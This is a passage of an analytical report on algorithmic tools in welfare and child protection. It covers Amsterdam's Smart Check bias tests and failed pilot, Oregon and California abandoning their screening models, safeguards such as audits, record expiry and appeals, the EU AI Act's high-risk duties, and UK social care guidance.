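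The city took many steps to make the model fair. It chose a type of algorithm whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 items such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It consulted data protection officials and paid the consultancy Deloitte for a review. It also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates got some variables removed but still wanted the project stopped. It argued that a scheme affecting every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

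Journalists obtained the model and its results and published them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Their figures show why it is hard even to tell whether such a model is fair. The table gives the first version's results per 1,000 applicants in each group, calculated from the published percentages.

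| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Application deserved investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of blameless applicants who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

A blameless applicant without Dutch citizenship was far more likely to be investigated than a blameless Dutch one, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both were true because the city's investigators had judged that a larger share of the non-Dutch applications deserved investigation. When these rates differ between groups, no realistic model can equalise every measure at once. The city chose to equalise the third row, the share of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

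However, the investigators' judgments are a weak basis for training and testing the model. The city admitted that labelling an application as worthy of investigation was open to interpretation. If investigators were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the model learned to do the same, and the test counted this as accurate.

The first version failed the city's test. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationality. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often.

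To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases in which investigators had found a problem if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It did the opposite for cases without a problem. This weakened the link in the training data between problems and features common among foreign applicants. In a retest on past data, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally.

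The live pilot in the summer of 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, now against Dutch citizens and women. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model's main purpose was to send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among them, but it sent more people and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify.

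Some of the reversal may be due to chance, and neither account gives a margin of error. If, to use invented figures, half the applicants were women and a tenth of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a 22 percent difference would mean 88 wrongly flagged women and 72 men, a gap that chance could easily produce. The excess of flags is better explained. Because the training cases were all past investigations, more than half had been judged worthy of investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low as a result, and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags but not the change in bias.

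The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened each application during the pilot. Without those parallel human decisions, the city could not tell whether the model had got worse or the applicants had changed.

Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Critics on the city council thought the money would have been better spent on staff. But the pilot was useful because it showed, before the city had committed itself, that the correction did not work in live use as it had seemed to on past cases. The project manager wanted another 12 months to refine the model, and the city would probably have agreed if it had already replaced its caseworkers.

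The decision to stop did not necessarily help the applicants, because they went back to caseworkers whose choices were also biased, by the city's own measurements. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center.

### Why Oregon and California gave up

American agencies have relied less on measurements when withdrawing tools. Oregon's child protection department told staff in May 2022 that it would stop using its screening algorithm at the end of June. The Associated Press had just published an investigation of Allegheny's tool, which had inspired Oregon's. The AP reported that Oregon officials were switching to Structured Decision Making, a set of standard questions that a screener answers about the allegation and the family. Officials said this method would lead to better and more racially equitable choices, and that the algorithm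 did not fit the new process.

The tool Oregon dropped was one of the few with an explicit correction for race. Its developers had set a separate cut-off for each racial and ethnic group to spread errors evenly. The reported reasons for dropping it did not include any measurement of how it had changed decisions. A questionnaire is easier to explain to a parent, but staff fill it in using their judgment, and Oregon gave no evidence that it would produce smaller racial gaps.

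The Associated Press reported that California's social services department spent about $195,000 developing a statewide predictive model, then abandoned it in 2019, partly out of concern that it would worsen racial inequities. The department never used the model to score families in live screening, so nobody knows whether the concern was justified. The decision did not bind the counties, and Los Angeles went on to develop its own model.

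A state may reasonably refuse a tool on principle or because the public does not trust it. But these two decisions, like the adoption of such tools elsewhere, are weak evidence of whether the tools work.

### Fewer records, and more recent ones

Using fewer kinds of record is among the least expensive safeguards, and the evidence for it comes from refitting models on old cases. When the ACLU's auditors removed juvenile probation, the "ever" predictors and treatment records from the Allegheny model, it ranked families almost as well. No agency has published a live comparison. A county could easily run one by calculating a second score from fewer kinds of record in the background, showing staff only the official score, and comparing the two after a year.

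Expiry dates have the same kind of support, because dropping the "ever" predictors hardly reduced the model's accuracy. Nobody has tested how the loss grows as the limit gets shorter, but fitting a model with several limits could show where accuracy starts to fall. The right limit may also depend on the record. A serious assault on a child may be worth using for 15 years, and a booking that led to no charge may not be worth using at all. Oregon's 18-month limit does not show what older records would have added.

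Expiry dates on records only help if they apply to every copy. Michigan's police system still listed a warrant in Walter Barry's name long after a county had said it would be removed.

### Keeping the score from later decision makers

Allegheny does not show its score to investigators or caseworkers, but no study has compared investigators who see such a score with those who don't.

The Northampton trial comes nearest to testing Allegheny's rule of hiding the score from investigators. Its extra foster care placements confirm that a score can sway decisions after the first call, but they don't show whether hiding it is right. The rule prevents needless removals if the extra children were safe at home, but leaves similar children in danger if they were not. To find out, a county would have to show the score to randomly chosen investigators and then follow the children through hospital records.

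Hiding the score from investigators may also not be fully effective, because an investigator sent to a home over a mild allegation can guess that a high score is the reason.

### Notice and appeal

The law in many places relies on people to correct wrong records, which they can do only if they know those records have been used. Since the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, American welfare recipients have had a constitutional right to a hearing before the government stops their payments. In the European Union, the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention, and to contest the outcome, when a decision that seriously affects them is based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice widened this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily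 on it. On that reasoning, a public body cannot escape the rule merely by having an official sign off each result.

There seems to be no evaluation of whether better notices lead to fewer wrongful decisions, but there is evidence that poor ones work badly. In Michigan, hearings reversed 13 disqualifications based on the warrant match, while the state wrote to about 18,200 people after the class action. Individual appeals therefore corrected fewer than one case for every thousand that the lawsuit did. Some of those people may have been properly disqualified under the correct test, but that could not explain so large a difference.

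An agency could test a more detailed letter without much difficulty. It could send half of its claimants the standard letter and the other half one that names the record behind the decision and the office that holds it, and explains how to dispute it. It could then count appeals, reversals and people who lose payments they were due.

Families face practical as well as legal obstacles to checking the records behind child protection scores. They can find errors only if they see the entries used to produce the score, and some of those entries concern other people in the household or the person who made the report. Allegheny's portal avoids part of this problem by showing residents their own service history, but there are no published figures on how many errors people have found through it.

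### Outside audits and outside outcomes

Outsiders have found faults that the agencies missed or did not look for. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did test Smart Check for bias, but the journalists found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city later confirmed that it had not tested for bias against applicants with children.

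Privacy law usually stops an agency from giving outsiders its files, so in the Amsterdam audit the journalists wrote the tests and the city ran them on its own computers. The city returned only totals, broken down by eight characteristics and by stage of the project. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have invented the numbers. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. Even so, a similar arrangement would suit an agency that holds child protection records and cannot release them.

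Nobody has systematically studied whether audits change what agencies do. The analysis of Smart Check appeared after the city had dropped the tool. Chicago's inspector general published its criticism of the Strategic Subject List after the police had shut the list down, and Allegheny kept its tool after the ACLU's audit. Audits may work mainly because officials expect them, but that effect would be very hard to measure.

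An audit's reliability also depends on the outcome it uses. Amsterdam judged its model by its own investigators' opinions, just as the early Allegheny evaluation judged screeners by whether investigators agreed with them. Hospital records don't depend on investigators' judgments. In Allegheny, they showed that scores were less closely linked to injuries for Black children, which data on removals alone would have hidden. That check used past data. Among these studies, only the Colorado trial used hospital records to judge live decisions.

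Outcome data from outside the system is also incomplete. Hospital records miss neglect that never leads to an injury, and they depend on which families seek care. A benefit office has no obvious equivalent to hospital records, but it could ask a separate team to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without telling the team which were which.

### Watching for faults after launch

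Allegheny's zeros show how a fault can spread unnoticed. Staff compensated for some of the wrong scores, but each score appeared as a number without the facts behind it. The researchers think that displaying those facts might have let staff spot the fault, but might also have led them to rely on the display and stop opening the original files.

An automatic alarm could have caught this fault more reliably than a person. If 40 percent of families normally have an earlier report and the figure on the live system drops to 15 percent in a week, something has broken. The researchers measured the damage with the same kind of comparison, between the inputs used on the day and the inputs recalculated later. Nobody has published a comparison of agencies with and without such alarms. The case for them rests on their low cost and on the faults already known, including the Chicago scores that police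 kept using for more than two years without an update.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union has turned many of these safeguards into law, though the duties are not yet in force. The AI Act bans some crime predictions and allows other uses, which it lists as "high-risk", under conditions. These include several kinds of police software and AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. A listed system can avoid the "high-risk" label if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

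The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life; check the training data for errors and bias; document the design; build in automatic logs; test and declare accuracy; design the system so that people can oversee and overrule it; register it in an EU database; monitor it in use and report serious incidents |
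| Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign trained people to oversee the system; check that input data are relevant; keep logs for at least six months; tell people when the system helps to make a decision about them |
| Public bodies as deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use |

People can demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Police use is exempt from some transparency requirements, and police systems are listed in a part of the database that the public cannot see.

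For most of the uses on the list, providers assess their own compliance and no outside body has to approve the system. The Act therefore requires extensive paperwork that an auditor could use, but usually doesn't require an audit. The evidence also supports some of its requirements better than others. Providers must help overseers avoid relying too much on a machine, which is a sensible response to Allegheny's 57 percent. The Act is less useful for a team like Douglas County's, which hardly used the score.

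Coverage also has gaps. The list does not name child protection, so a tool like Allegheny's would count only if regulators regard a child protection investigation as an essential public service. A simple match that uses a rule people wrote, such as Michigan's, probably would not count as AI.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU adopted amendments, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that delayed the start for these uses to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards companies need were late. Systems that public authorities use before the duties begin have until August 2030, unless a significant redesign brings them under the rules sooner. So there is no evidence yet on whether the duties work.

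### British guidance on children's social care

England has advice instead of law. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (April 2024) takes councils through the life of a tool for children's social care. It advises them to identify the problem first and ask whether they have the skills to build anything, then choose a type of tool and carry out an ethics check. Later steps cover testing, monitoring and switching the tool off. The companion volume, *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers*, urges councils to design tools with social workers and the families they affect.

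Two years later, in March 2026, the department opened a call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), and said it had "limited information" on how councils were using the technology. It set a deadline of 1 May and promised a response that summer (Department for Education, 2026).

On 20 November 2026 the education and health departments published joint guidance for children's and adults' services, Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The announcement, Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), says the guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The examples in the announcement are about office work, such as transcribing conversations, translating and searching long case histories, and it does not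 mention predicting which children are at risk. It reports that an AI tool cut administrative time by 63 percent in a Swindon pilot.

The change of emphasis fits the evidence from the 2020 study, whose critics in the profession argued that software should collect case histories and route documents instead of forecasting harm. But a summary of a case history can still shape a decision. If the software leaves out an old allegation or attaches a stranger's record, the social worker has the same problem as a screener with a wrong score, but there is no score that anyone could check against what happened next.

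Both sets of guidance are non-statutory, so councils may depart from them. In 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care asked for councils that buy a predictive model to publish how many children the model misses and how many it wrongly flags, but neither set of guidance requires this.
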